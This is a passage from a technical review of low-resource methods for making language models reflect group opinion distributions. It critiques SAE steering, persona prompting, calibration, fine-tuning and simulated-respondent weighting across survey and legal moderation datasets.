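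Gemma's 77.7 with full feedback is by far the highest legal score in the paper, possibly because the prompts included the annotators' reasons for the labels it had to predict. Luo and colleagues describe the hate speech feedback as the texts of five randomly chosen rules. But they also say that the full-feedback setting used all the feedback available in the labelled data, and the prompt has a place for notes on the individual post. The law students wrote those notes to explain why they had judged a post to be a violation. For example, the notes on a post calling women objects include the phrases "degrades women" and "Wilful promotion of hatred".

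The way the researchers built the dataset also helps explain why a few examples in the prompt worked so well. The students had turned harmless posts into violations with small edits, such as replacing a mild insult with a slur, and many of the harmless posts were already unlike the violations. A model can therefore classify many of the posts correctly by spotting certain words. Luo and colleagues suspect that the few-shot models did this instead of using the differences between the rules. This is a fair objection to using the dataset to test perspectives, but it also applies to the steering results.

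### Misinformation and the three annotators

The highest score for misinformation in the table is 18.9. In the 2024 study, Luo and colleagues calculated that answering "misinformation" for every tweet scores 23.1 and answering at random scores 18.4. Individual law students averaged 71.1 when scored against the majority's verdict. The 2025 test set may contain a smaller share of misinformation than the full dataset, but the share would have to fall from 13 to about 10 per cent for a score of 18.9 to beat answering "misinformation" every time.

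Steering raised Llama's score from 16.1 to 16.9, which is about what flagging a random quarter of the tweets would score at the full dataset's rate of misinformation. A small model can do better, since Llama 3 8B scored 30.7 in the 2024 study with a different prompt and no legal documents to consult. The choice of model and prompt therefore seems to matter far more here than steering or pluralistic decoding.

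Steering also made Llama worse at identifying "unsure" posts. Its F1 score for "unsure" fell from 25 without steering to 5 with it, while full feedback raised it to about 37. These scores can be calculated from the macro-F1, which on this task is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "unsure", by doubling it and subtracting the "yes" score. The drop matters because a moderation system ought to recognise posts that need more investigation.

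Llama's micro-F1 on misinformation, which depends heavily on the many "no" labels, rose from 30.6 to 71.8 with steering. Some of that increase may come from fewer "unsure" or unusable answers to harmless tweets rather than fewer false accusations of misinformation, which complicates the claim about false positives.

Luo and colleagues built three vectors for this task, one for each annotator. Used alone with Llama, the vectors scored 14.7, 18.5 and 17.2. The second and third scored higher than all three combined (16.9), and the first scored lower than no steering. The third made Llama answer "yes" more often, which raised recall and lowered precision. With Gemma, the first annotator's vector also scored lower than no steering (11.0 compared with 12.6).

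The three annotators, one of whom looks stricter than the others in legal judgements, may not be three individual people. The dataset has three judgements per tweet from a pool of eleven students. Unless the same three students happened to annotate all the tuning samples, "annotator 1" is just the first judgement listed for each tweet, and the vector is an average over several people. Luo and colleagues don't say which is the case. To test whether a vector can capture one person's perspective, researchers would have to build it from that person's comments and compare its predictions with that person's own labels.

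### What was low-resource

The experiment combines a method that needs few annotations with one that needs many. Full feedback requires comments on every test question. Six perspectives on each of the roughly 5,550 survey questions left for testing would come to about 33,000 comments. Machines wrote these, so they required no human annotation, but the law students wrote the comments for the legal tasks.

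Steering used 50 annotated samples and needs no comments for new questions. Using up to 150 samples brought no further improvement. This suggests that the remaining error comes from applying the same correction to every question, since averaging over more samples would have reduced random noise in the steering vector. The paper reports no results for fewer than 50 samples, so ten or twenty might have worked just as well.

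"Annotated" meant different things on different tasks. The 50 samples for the survey task contain no human judgement. On the legal tasks, only about 39 of the 50 samples had written comments, and Luo and colleagues filled the remaining places at random. They also compared vectors built from comments on individual posts with vectors built from the general text of a rule, and neither was clearly better on hate speech. This helps developers, who can copy a rule for free, but it weakens the idea that a few expert comments convey a perspective that general guidelines can't.

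The figure of 50 also leaves out the cost of training the SAE.

### Is it the decoding rule or the comments?

Full feedback, which gave the model comments to read and merged the predictions with the pluralistic decoding rule, produced the best survey results for both models. Luo and colleagues' main table doesn't separate the effects of these two changes, because it has no row in which the model read the same comments and the software simply averaged the predictions.

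The closest available comparison is with *Modular Pluralism*, where plain averaging over six comments reduced the distance for the base version of Llama 2 13B by 17 per cent. Pluralistic decoding reduced it by 29 per cent for Llama 3.1 and 42 per cent for Gemma. The models, the community comments and the number of questions all differ, so the difference can't be attributed to the decoding rule. Some of it may come from the mixed set of community models, which had also done better under plain averaging.

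Luo and colleagues compared the two merging rules directly only once, with steering. Pluralistic decoding tied with the average on Llama's survey distance and did worse on the other five main scores. For Gemma, it raised the survey distance from 0.289 to 0.318 and lowered the hate speech score from 21.4 to 15.2. However, it slightly improved the macro-F1 on the survey questions for both models. Luo and colleagues suspect that steering had already moved the model too far from what it learned. The comparison may therefore be a poor test of the rule in its intended setting. But together with their remark that the rule barely changed outputs in early trials, it suggests that the comments produced most of the improvement.

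### Layers, luck and the authors' own caveats

The best layer for steering varied with the task, the model and the vector. Layers 30 and 31 were best for Llama on the survey questions, but its scores on both legal tasks dropped there. In Gemma, which has 42 layers, the same two layers were the worst for the vectors based on right-wing Reddit users and on Asian culture. Luo and colleagues also compared SAEs of two sizes on Llama, and the scores fluctuated from layer to layer without a clear pattern. The hate speech plots cover only about the last seven of Llama's 32 layers, so they don't show results for the middle layers, where most other studies steer.

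The paper reports results "at the chosen layer" but gives no rule for choosing it and describes no separate set of questions for making the choice. If the researchers picked the layer with the best test score, the steering results are too optimistic. The direct question and the few-shot prompt don't involve choosing a layer, so they couldn't have benefited in the same way. Steering would then have lost on hate speech despite this advantage, and its small wins elsewhere might be due to the choice of layer.

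Luo and colleagues ran each experiment once and give no error bars, because they read probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. This removes one source of chance, but they also drew the few-shot examples, the five hate speech rules and some of the tuning samples at random, and a different draw could have changed the scores. The test data add more uncertainty. A vector that finds 26 of 55 violations has a recall of 47 per cent, but its recall on another 55 such posts could easily be anywhere from 34 to 60 per cent. The four similar vectors in the table found between 26 and 30 violations, so they can't be meaningfully ranked. Llama's deficit of 2.6 points against few-shot prompting could also be chance, though Gemma's deficit of 25 points almost certainly isn't.

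Small details of the prompt also affected the results. Gemma tended to begin its reply with a tag for bold text, so Luo and colleagues added the tag to the end of its prompts to get an answer. They also warn that adding a space after "Answer:" can change the results dramatically. Because base models are this sensitive to format, part of any method's gain may come from getting the model to answer in the expected form.

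The researchers list several other limitations. They didn't test how inconsistent annotators would affect a vector, and they don't know whether SAEs will work as well for larger models. They worry that steering could make it easier to manipulate a model into ignoring its safeguards. They also write that SAE vectors interact badly with other changes to the base model, including alignment training. This is a serious restriction because most people use models that have had such training.

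## What a small annotation budget buys with simpler methods

Steering with 50 annotated samples did not clearly beat a prompt with a few examples, so this section looks at what simpler methods can do. They range from adding a sentence to the prompt, which uses no human data, to fine-tuning on more than 10,000 measured answer distributions.

### Naming the group

Persona prompting, which tells the model to answer as a member of a named group, needs no annotations and works through any company's service. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested it on 15 models with 92 questions from OpinionQA, the World Values Survey and the Wellcome Global Monitor, a 2018 survey of attitudes to science and health in over 140 countries. They asked each question once without a persona and once after telling the model to imagine being,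 for example, a woman or a Hindu. They scored the answers with the alignment score of Santurkar and colleagues, multiplied by 100.

Naming the group brought no consistent gain. For stated percentages, the average over all models went from 80.3 to 79.4 on the Wellcome questions, from 80.9 to 82.9 on OpinionQA and from 77.7 to 75.4 on the World Values Survey. Individual models changed more, with OLMo 2 7B gaining ten points on the Wellcome questions and Llama 3.2 90B losing three on OpinionQA.

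The benchmark by Meister and colleagues seems to contradict this, at least for politics.

| | OpinionQA | Book ratings | GlobalOpinionQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group named | 0.414 | 0.232 | – |
| Group named | 0.232 | 0.265 | 0.330 |
| Group named, five examples | 0.203 | 0.214 | 0.249 |
| Uniform answer | 0.381 | 0.223 | 0.486 |

*Total variation from the groups' real answers (lower is better), averaged over the stated percentages of five models. Calculated from the results of Meister and colleagues.*

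On OpinionQA, naming the group cut the error by 44 per cent. But without a group the models did worse than the uniform answer, which suggests that they were not estimating public opinion. A prompt that asks for the answers of "a group of Democrats" specifies both that the answers should come from people and which people. A control prompt that named only "Americans" would separate the two effects. Meister and colleagues also drew their questions from a set on which groups disagree, so the group's name was more informative than it would be on an average question.

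On the book ratings, naming the group made all five models worse. The models exaggerated how keen Democrats are on reading. Simulated Democrats answered that they were "very likely" to read a given book 25 per cent of the time and "very unlikely" 13 per cent, while real Democrats gave these answers 12 and 33 per cent of the time. A group's name helps when the model's stereotype of the group is roughly right about the question, but a developer without data cannot tell when that is.

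Such prompts also work poorly on reward models, which score responses during preference training. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examined seven open reward models, using a softmax to turn each model's scores for the answer options into a distribution. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the groups they matched best were largely the same, including Americans from the South with less formal education. Elle found no evidence that prompting could steer the models away from these leanings. A developer therefore can't count on adapting one reward model to twenty groups by writing a prompt for each.

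### Five examples in the prompt

Adding examples requires some data. Meister and colleagues gave the model five other survey questions with the named group's real answer distributions. Compared with giving only the group's name, this reduced the average error by 12 per cent on OpinionQA, 19 per cent on the book ratings and 25 per cent on GlobalOpinionQA. It also removed much of the stereotype about Democrats and books. Even so, the models did barely better than the uniform answer on the book ratings.

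The method draws on more data than five examples. For every test question, the researchers looked up the ten most similar questions in the dataset, then kept the five whose answer distributions were most distinct, so that the model couldn't just copy one. To have enough questions to choose from, they kept only the countries with at least 600 other questions in GlobalOpinionQA, which left 19 of 138. The method therefore suits groups that pollsters have already surveyed at length. If a group had only five recorded distributions, most new questions would have no close match.

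Kambhatla and colleagues tested a case closer to that one, using five distributions drawn at random as examples. When the prompt named no group, the examples raised the average score of five leading models from 82.3 to 86.3 on the Wellcome questions, from 83.5 to 88.0 on OpinionQA and from 74.6 to 81.1 on the World Values Survey. When the prompt named a group, they lowered the Wellcome score from 84.0 to 79.1 and the OpinionQA score from 83.4 to 80.1. The examples were drawn from all groups, so a model told to imagine being a Hindu may have been given the answers of widows and Republicans, which could explain the drop.

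Similar methods exist for individuals. The reward model of Poddar and colleagues needs several comparisons by the same person, and Spectrum Tuning lets a model infer a person's outlook from earlier answers in the prompt. Such answers are easy to collect, since one volunteer can give dozens in a sitting. They help predict that person's next answer, but a developer would need answers from many randomly chosen members to learn how opinion is split within a group.

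### Correcting the output with a regression

Calibration corrects the model's predictions without changing the model or the prompt. The developer compares some of the model's predicted distributions with real ones, fits a correction, and applies it to the predictions for new questions.

Kambhatla and colleagues illustrate their version with a question about trust in doctors and nurses. The model predicts shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0 for the four options, and the real shares are 0.25, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.15. They pair each predicted share with the real share for the same option, so the first pair is 0.6 and 0.25. Using pairs from many questions and groups, they fit a regression to estimate real shares from predicted ones. For a new question, they correct each option's share separately and rescale the results to sum to 1.

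Calibration raised the alignment score in 94.8 per cent of the combinations of model, dataset, prompt and readout, and by 16.3 per cent on average. Most of the gain came from the weaker readouts. When the researchers counted five sampled answers, without naming a group, the average gain on each dataset was between 13 and 21 points, compared with between 4 and 7 for stated percentages.

The correction knows nothing about the question, the group or the meaning of an option. It sees one number at a time, so two options with the same predicted share must receive the same corrected share. (The paper's own illustration breaks this rule, turning the two predictions of 0.2 into 0.7 and 0.1.) Some algebra shows what a straight-line fit can do. Suppose all the questions have k options. Every distribution sums to 1, so both the predicted and the real shares average 1/k, and a least-squares line always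 passes through the point of averages. With b for its slope, the corrected share is

q′(i) = 1/k + b ( q(i) − 1/k ) = b q(i) + (1 − b)/k.

This mixes the model's distribution, with weight b, and the uniform distribution, with weight 1 − b. Fitting it to the four pairs above gives a slope b of only 0.105 and a corrected distribution of 0.29, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.22. The total variation distance from the real answers falls from 0.45 to 0.26, but the uniform distribution does slightly better, at 0.25.

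The researchers chose between linear regressions and random forests, which average many decision trees and can fit a curve. The lasso, one of the linear regressions, penalises the size of the slope. In the software library they used, the slope is zero whenever the covariance between predicted and real shares is no larger than the penalty, and the smallest penalty they list is 0.1. The covariance is 0.005 in the example above, and would be only 0.07 for a model that predicted a 100% share for the right answer to the Pew question about education spending. Unless the researchers rescaled the data first, almost any lasso they could have selected would return the same share for every option, whatever the model predicted.

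### The score that keeps coming back

The results suggest this happened often. When the prompt named no group, 25 of the 44 calibrated scores on the World Values Survey were exactly 80.3, across Claude, Llama, Mistral and OLMo models whose original scores ranged from 42.9 to 84.5. The breakdown by group makes coincidence very unlikely, though rounding might produce a few such ties. Before calibration, the stated percentages of Claude 3.5, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral Large scored 75.2, 64.6 and 72.8. After it, the three models had identical scores for every age band, religion and level of education, such as 81.6 for people aged 16 to 24 and 86.0 for Hindus. Three different sets of predictions can only give the same results in every group if the correction has discarded them. If it assigns every option the same share, rescaling produces the uniform distribution.

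If so, 80.3 is the score of the uniform answer on these questions. The recurring scores on the other datasets are 81.8 for the Wellcome survey and 88.4 for OpinionQA. All three also appear as *uncalibrated* scores for repeated answers from the smallest Llama model, perhaps because the software replaced unusable answers with the uniform answer.

| | Stated percentages | After calibration | Recurring score |
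|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Global Monitor | 80.3 | 86.9 | 81.8 |
| OpinionQA | 80.9 | 85.1 | 88.4 |
| World Values Survey | 77.7 | 81.8 | 80.3 |

*Average alignment scores with no group named (higher is better), from Kambhatla and colleagues. That the last column is the uniform answer's score is an inference.*

On average, the models' own percentages were below the recurring score on all three datasets. Calibration raised them clearly above that score only on the Wellcome questions. On OpinionQA the calibrated answers did worse than the recurring score, so a developer would have done better without the language model. Calibration did somewhat better on the World Values Survey when the prompt named the group, with an average of 83.8. The regression therefore sometimes retains some of the model's useful information, but much less than the 16.3 per cent figure suggests.

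This reading would also explain why Kambhatla and colleagues find that the choice of model matters less after calibration, since a correction that ignores the model must have that effect. They suggest that models exaggerate the differences between groups and that calibration may reduce this exaggeration. They may be right, but a uniform answer removes all differences between groups, including real ones.

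The groups that the models had matched worst gained most on the Wellcome questions. Averaged over five models, Southern Africa rose from 74.4 to 85.9 and South America from 73.3 to 83.9. Australia and New Zealand fell from 85.6 to 82.6, and Northern Europe from 86.2 to 84.1. A model that was already accurate could lose much more, as Llama 3.2 90B did when it dropped from 94.7 to 84.8 on Northern Europe. The researchers fitted one regression for all the groups together, and a correction large enough to fix the worst predictions makes the best ones worse. They expect a separate regression for each group to do better but did not test this. Few of the differences for single groups were statistically significant, because each group had only four to six test examples.

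The regression usually needed only one to ten measured distributions to come close to its final accuracy. This is unsurprising if it mostly learns how much to flatten the model's predictions, since that requires estimating little more than one number. With five distributions, no group's accuracy was significantly lower than with the full training set, and the largest drop was 2.4 points. These counts exclude the development questions, a tenth of each dataset, which the researchers used to choose the type of regression and its settings. Corrections fitted on two datasets also improved most scores on the third, which again suggests that they mostly reduce overconfidence in general rather than capture the views of any particular population.

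A developer can try calibration in minutes, and should compute the uniform answer's score first. The tests above used only about nine held-out questions across the three datasets, so another split could change all of these numbers.

### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning can teach a model about the questions themselves. Jo trained Llama 3.2 1B on about 1,050 OpinionQA questions with a cross-entropy loss, where the target for each option letter was the share of the American public that chose that option. On questions the model had not seen, its average Wasserstein distance from the public's answers was 0.13. Before fine-tuning, the distance was 0.22, or 0.17 with the best single temperature.

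Very high temperatures give a nearly uniform answer. If the temperature search included them, the uniform answer can't be much better than 0.17, so the trained model must have learned more than to spread its probabilities. The model nearly matched the 0.11 that Jo obtained by using the answers to choose the best temperature for each question. But the target was the public as a whole, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same training would distinguish one group from another.

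Jo also trained on one topic at a time and tested on the others, and nearly every pairing improved results. Training on questions about COVID-19 or politics helped most with questions about trust in institutions, and training on questions about technology companies helped most with questions about online life. So a developer with a budget for one survey doesn't need to cover every topic, though related topics help more.

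The side effects were hard to foresee. The survey-trained model wrote free text as before but did worse on MMLU, the general knowledge test, in almost all the subjects shown. Jo suspects that training it to spread probability over the letters A to D lowered its accuracy on questions with one right letter. A second model, trained on about 870 questions from the game show *Family Feud*, where contestants guess the most popular answers in a poll of 100 people, improved on MMLU but got worse at creative tasks. It broke off about one story in three and told the set-up of a joke without the punchline. It probably learned to stop early because its training answers were only a word or two long.

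### Weighting a crowd of simulated people

A method between calibration and fine-tuning uses survey answers to choose among simulated respondents. Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, first have a language model write up to 300 character profiles from lists of attributes such as ideology or attitude to risk. The software keeps adding the kinds of profile that produce the most varied answers, and so far it has used no human data. Each simulated person then answers the survey's questions, and a lasso regression finds weights w(j) that bring the weighted answers close to the real shares:

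r(i, k) ≈ Σ w(j) d(j, i, k),

where r(i, k) is the share of people who chose option k on question i, and d(j, i, k) is 1 if simulated person j chose it and 0 otherwise. The lasso here sets most weights to zero and leaves a small panel. The panel answers new questions from the same survey with the weights unchanged.

Wang and colleagues don't expect the profiles to resemble the population, and accept any mixture that reproduces its answers. In 14 Pew surveys, their method's mean squared error on held-out questions was 0.014, compared with 0.025 for profiles from a simple request for diversity and 0.029 for profiles based on US census data, both with fitted weights. Generating the profiles and answers cost about 80 cents per survey. In one survey, replacing the fitted weights with a plain average raised the error from 0.009 to 0.033, so most of the accuracy came from the weights, which were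 fitted to the survey data.

A test on Hong Kong supports the idea that variety among profiles matters more than their resemblance to the target population. Profiles written for Americans, reweighted to match Hong Kong's answers, gave a lower average error than profiles written for Hong Kong. But the Hong Kong profiles more often had the lower error on the questions where the two populations differed most, which a pluralistic model most needs to get right.

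The method needs a moderate amount of data. Each Pew survey in this test has between 67 and 139 questions, and the method uses the real answers to 85 per cent of them to predict the rest. It is therefore better suited to filling gaps in a survey than to predicting opinion without any existing answers. Wang and colleagues propose using it to estimate how people would have answered a question that an earlier wave of a survey left out. With 72 questions common to two waves of the World Values Survey, a version of the method had 12 per cent less squared error on test questions than assuming that opinion had not changed.

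### The same questions for every method

Wu and colleagues compared both kinds of training with methods that use no survey answers. They split GlobalOpinionQA into 730 training questions and 1,191 test questions, with no question in both sets. Most questions have answers from several countries, so the training set held 10,608 measured distributions. For fine-tuning, they used a 2025 method by Cao, Liu and colleagues, which trains the model's next-token probabilities to match the real share of people who chose each answer. Prompts to Proxies learns separate weights for each country, so the comparison below covers only the 19 countries where it could run.

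| | Survey answers used | Mistral 7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question naming the country | No | 0.329 | 0.410 | 0.395 | 0.418 |
| Modular Pluralism | No | 0.305 | 0.313 | 0.305 | 0.315 |
| Demographic Pluralism | No | 0.291 | 0.267 | 0.265 | 0.279 |
| Prompts to Proxies | Yes | 0.360 | 0.320 | 0.305 | 0.290 |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | 0.215 | 0.376 | 0.545 | 0.320 |

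*Average Jensen-Shannon distance on unseen questions in 19 countries (lower is better), from Wu and colleagues.*

Demographic Pluralism, which averages many generated opinions, beat fine-tuning on three of four models. Wu and colleagues, who developed it, present this as an advantage over training on opinion data. However, fine-tuned Mistral had the lowest distance in the table by a wide margin. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 gave a distance of 0.545, well above the 0.395 from asking the same model directly. Training on real opinion shares should not move a model further from them, so this run probably failed for a technical reason, such as unsuitable settings. The researchers ran each method once.

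A developer with this much data would not have to accept the failed run. The researchers had set aside 167 further questions for validation, and testing each trained model on those would have exposed the failure. It therefore makes sense to compare the best model for each method. On the full test set, the result is 0.217 for fine-tuning and 0.270 for Demographic Pluralism. Fine-tuning's result is a fifth lower, and it used about 10,600 measured distributions.

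Prompts to Proxies did poorly here, and with Mistral it was worse than asking directly. In its original paper, it did much better against the same fine-tuning method. On World Values Survey questions about politics and culture, with training questions on other topics, fine-tuning on about 8,400 entries from 46 countries scored 0.78 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. Prompts to Proxies scored between 0.71 and 0.75 in three places, with at most 185 training entries in each, and it picked the most common answer more often than fine-tuning did. That test used Gemini 2.0 Flash to play the simulated people. Wang and colleagues found that smaller models did worse in this role, and the models in the table have between about 4 and 14 billion parameters. A small model may give too few distinct answers for any weighting to help.

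### How many respondents is a model worth?

Distances on different scales make it hard to judge whether a method is good enough to use. A more practical measure is the number of real people a pollster would need to survey for an equally accurate answer.

The benchmark by Meister and colleagues supplies the two numbers needed: an average error of 0.115 for 30 random draws from a group's true distribution, and 0.226 for the best model, Opus with stated percentages. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of people, so the sample with the model's error has

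n = 30 × ( 0.115 / 0.226 )² ≈ 7.8.

On average, the model's estimate was about as accurate as asking eight randomly chosen members of the group. Asking thirty would have halved the error.

The average covers very different cases, as the same calculation for each dataset shows.

| | OpinionQA | Book ratings | GlobalOpinionQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform answer | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Opus, group named | 10 | 5 | 3 |
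| Opus, group named, five examples | 26 | 9 | 6 |

*Respondents per question whose answers would have the same average error. Calculated from the results of Meister and colleagues.*

On the book ratings, an answer with no information is also worth eight people, because opinions were spread fairly evenly. A score expressed as a number of respondents therefore needs a baseline, like any other score. The 26 for OpinionQA is probably too high. It is based on an error of 0.136 for 30 draws, but the formula for sampling noise gives only 0.10 for the education question, which is about as far from uniform as the average question in that dataset. With an error of 0.10, the model would be worth 15 people.

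The calculation assumes that the respondents are a random sample and all answer honestly, which no pollster achieves. It also treats the survey results as exact, though the book ratings come from small samples and are therefore noisy. The result is an average across questions, and on a single question the model may be worth a hundred people or fewer than one. The square-root rule is fairly accurate even for tiny samples. For one respondent to the education question, it predicts an error of 0.57, and the exact value is 0.59.

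The models in this calculation date from 2024, and newer ones may be worth more. The error of 0.226 is 62 per cent of the error from a uniform answer. The best model in SimBench, from 2025, had a ratio of 59 per cent on a different mix of questions, so a year of progress had not obviously made much difference.

Prompts to Proxies gives a similar figure. A share p estimated from n people has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/n. On the education question, p(1 − p) averages 0.147 over the four options. If that is typical, a mean squared error of 0.014 corresponds to asking about ten people per question (0.147/0.014). The two simpler sets of profiles would correspond to asking five or six.

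Eight or ten respondents is very few for a fixed questionnaire. A developer who can reach thirty members of a group can ask them all the questions in one sitting and do better than every prompting result in the table. But the developer has to go back to those people for each new question, while the model can answer a thousand more questions without them. The model's advantage therefore depends on how many questions will come up later and whether anyone will check its answers. A larger error is also easier to accept in a first draft of a questionnaire than in a decision about the group.

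A developer can also combine the two sources. The sample's errors come from random selection and are independent of the model's, so a suitably weighted average of the two estimates is more accurate than either. If the model's estimate is as accurate as a sample of eight people and the developer has asked sixteen, the best weights are one third for the model and two thirds for the sample, and the result is about as accurate as a sample of 24.

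## What matching a group's answers leaves out

Even if a developer had enough annotations to make a model choose each answer as often as the group does on every question, the model could still combine answers in ways that few real people would, or write something quite different when a user asked for an opinion in plain words. Some people also doubt that a model should match public opinion at all.

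### Which answers go together in one person

In an invented example, pollsters ask the same people whether shops should stay closed on Sundays and whether sports grounds should. Half answer yes to each question.

| | Agree with both | Shops only | Sports grounds only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Model that answers each question separately | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
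| Model with two fixed types of person | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

All three rows give 50 per cent agreement on each question, so both models would score perfectly on every distance used so far. But if a town council used them to estimate how many residents would object to opening both, it would get 25 or 50 per cent, when the true figure is 40. In general, if shares p and q agree with two statements, the share that agrees with both can lie anywhere between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q). Wu and Xiao (2026) point out in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* that this matters for simulating financial vulnerability, because knowing how many people have credit-card debt and how many have a car loan doesn't tell you how many have both.

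Methods that predict one distribution at a time, such as pluralistic decoding and calibration, produce the result in the second row unless the developer adds a rule for linking the answers. Persona prompts tend to produce the result in the third.

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of failure in two ways of representing groups. One was persona prompting of Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. The other was OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the same model, each fine-tuned on posts from a Reddit forum where one group answers questions, such as r/AskAGerman. The ten groups were men, women, two age bands, liberals, conservatives, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and people from the Middle East. For each group, they drew 500 answers to each of 193 questions from the World Values Survey.

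On single questions, fine-tuning moved the model's answers closer to the real answers for all ten groups and did better than persona prompting for eight of them. Persona prompting made the answers less varied than those of the unprompted model, while fine-tuning often made them more varied than people's answers.

To examine structure, the researchers averaged each group's answers to each question, leaving out 18 questions whose options have no order. For every pair of questions, they then computed the correlation between these averages across the ten groups. The correlation is positive if groups that score high on one question also tend to score high on the other. They compared the model's full set of correlations with the human set.

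| | Similarity to the human pattern (1 is perfect) | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.679 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.090 | 0.638 |
| Human averages, shuffled among the groups | −0.004 | 0.849 |
| One half of the human sample against the other | 0.999 | 0.006 |

*Correlations between questions, from Williams and colleagues.*

Both methods scored far closer to shuffled data than to a second sample of people. When the researchers merged the questions into 12 topics, the similarity rose to 0.240 for persona prompting and fell to −0.018 for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had been better on single questions, but it did not reproduce the pattern across topics. The researchers suggest that the ten separately trained versions may diverge from one another, whereas persona prompts all use the same model.

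However, these correlations are calculated across group averages, not individual people. A model that matched every group's distribution exactly would also match every group's average, and so all of these correlations. The low scores show that errors on single questions, which look tolerable on average, are large enough to distort the differences between groups. They can't show which answers go together in one person, because the researchers asked the model each question separately.

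Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, did make the comparison person by person, using three US surveys. Each prompt gave a real respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Simulated opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real ones, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced of the three models, was the most extreme. It answered all of a person's questions in one call, which may have added to the consistency of its answers.

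Adjusting the simulated answers on one of the surveys so that every question's overall distribution matched the real one still left correlations at 1.54 times the human level for a Qwen model and 2.43 times for a Gemma model. A program that used no language model and drew every answer independently from the real distribution for the respondent's party made the opposite error, producing correlations at about half the human level.

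Adding randomness doesn't solve the problem. Higher temperatures, invented life stories and instructions to hold mixed views weakened the correlations, but mainly by making each simulated person erratic. When Bang and colleagues had the Qwen personas answer twice, they were only 33 to 59 per cent as consistent as real people asked ten days apart. Their own method gives each persona lasting traits: a level of interest in politics, priorities among six values, and particular issues on which it disagrees with its party. These personas were 95 per cent as consistent as real people and had a correlation error of 1.68. Other personas, adjusted to be about as consistent as people, had errors of 2.24 to 2.54, and two samples of real people differed by 1.10. The method needs published results for the whole sample and for each party, but no individual's answers.

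A developer who has individuals' complete questionnaires can train on them. In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2026) fine-tuned one model on single questions and another on whole questionnaires. They then reweighted the second model's questionnaires until the share of each answer matched the first model's prediction. With 1,000 respondents to train on, the reweighted questionnaires were exactly as accurate on single questions as the first model, with a divergence of 0.054. But the error in Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer related questions, fell from 0.406 to 0.066. A thousand full questionnaires are more than a low-resource budget allows, though an existing survey would supply them.

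Asking a model the questions in turn, with its earlier answers in the prompt, would take fewer resources. Wu and Xiao tried this on Pew surveys with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option. The effects were mixed. Reversing the order of the last two questions changed the simulated population in both cases they tested. Checking for this order effect needs no human data. If the populations from two orders are a total variation distance D apart, at least one of them must be D/2 or more from the true population.

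### Which groups to match

The targets so far have been countries and demographic groups, largely because surveys record those. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) measured how well such labels predict a person's judgements. A language model read some of each person's past ratings and wrote a value profile, a short description of values that might explain them. A second model learned to predict the person's other ratings from the profile, from demographic details, or directly from those past ratings.

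The past ratings were the most informative. On the four largest datasets, profiles kept more than 70 per cent of the useful information in those ratings. Demographic details generally added little, except on OpinionQA, where political affiliation is a strong clue.

The researchers then sorted people into clusters. From 100 candidate profiles, the software searched for the two, four or eight that best predicted everyone's ratings when each person was assigned just one. Two clusters kept 51 per cent of the useful information on OpinionQA and 60 per cent on DICES, a collection of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. The clusters also predicted ratings better than the best single demographic attribute, without using more groups. Two clusters were better than the raters' country on DICES, and four were better than ideology on OpinionQA and religiosity on a set of hate speech ratings. Sorensen's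 thesis, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, describes the clusters as "far more predictive" than demographic groupings of the same size.

The meaning of the clusters depends on the subject. On OpinionQA they largely matched ideology, with one cluster made up almost entirely of conservatives. On DICES they cut across all the demographic groups and reflected how much offensive language a person tolerates. A developer who built a safety filter for each country would therefore miss most of what divides these raters.

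The comparison favours the clusters, because the software assigns each person to a cluster using their own ratings, while a demographic label comes with none. Still, a handful of ratings is easy to collect from a user, so clusters suit steerable pluralism well. They suit distributional pluralism less, because no census counts how many people in a country tolerate offensive language. To learn the clusters' sizes, the developer would have to collect ratings from a random sample of people. Sorensen and colleagues add a moral argument for using values over demographics: people can choose their values but not where they were born. They also warn that an inferred profile may be wrong, or may expose beliefs the person would rather keep private.

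Labels also invite stereotypes. In the book ratings of Meister and colleagues, simulated Democrats were "very unlikely" to read a given book 13 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for real Democrats. Wu and Xiao found a larger error for men who said they had traditional values. Jev predicted that 16 per cent of these men would see men and women as similar in workplace abilities, but 56 per cent did.

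Matching the group's overall share would correct these averages but might only shift the stereotype from the group to its subgroups. A model could reach the right 33 per cent for Democrats by predicting that every Democrat without a degree avoids books.

### From option letters to written replies

Almost all the evidence on matching comes from multiple-choice questions, but chatbot users ask questions in their own words and get answers in sentences. Some methods can't work for written answers. Calibration corrects numbers after the model has produced them, so it doesn't change what the model writes. A steering vector that mostly favours the letter A can't help when there are no lettered options. Persona prompts and pluralistic decoding can change written answers, but a good score on option letters doesn't show that those answers will reflect a group's views in the right proportions.

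The most direct evidence, from *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), is discouraging. The paper compares three ways of finding a model's stance on politicians' social media posts: a multiple-choice question and two prompts that call for open-ended text. The multiple-choice answer agreed with one of the open-ended answers in 75.8 per cent of cases, but all three agreed in only 48.9 per cent. Larger models were no more consistent, except in the DeepSeek family. Some of the disagreement arises because free text is hard to label, since one reader may see support for a policy where another sees only sympathy for the politician. The test also compares individual stances rather than distributions, so the differences could cancel out over many posts, though this isn't guaranteed.

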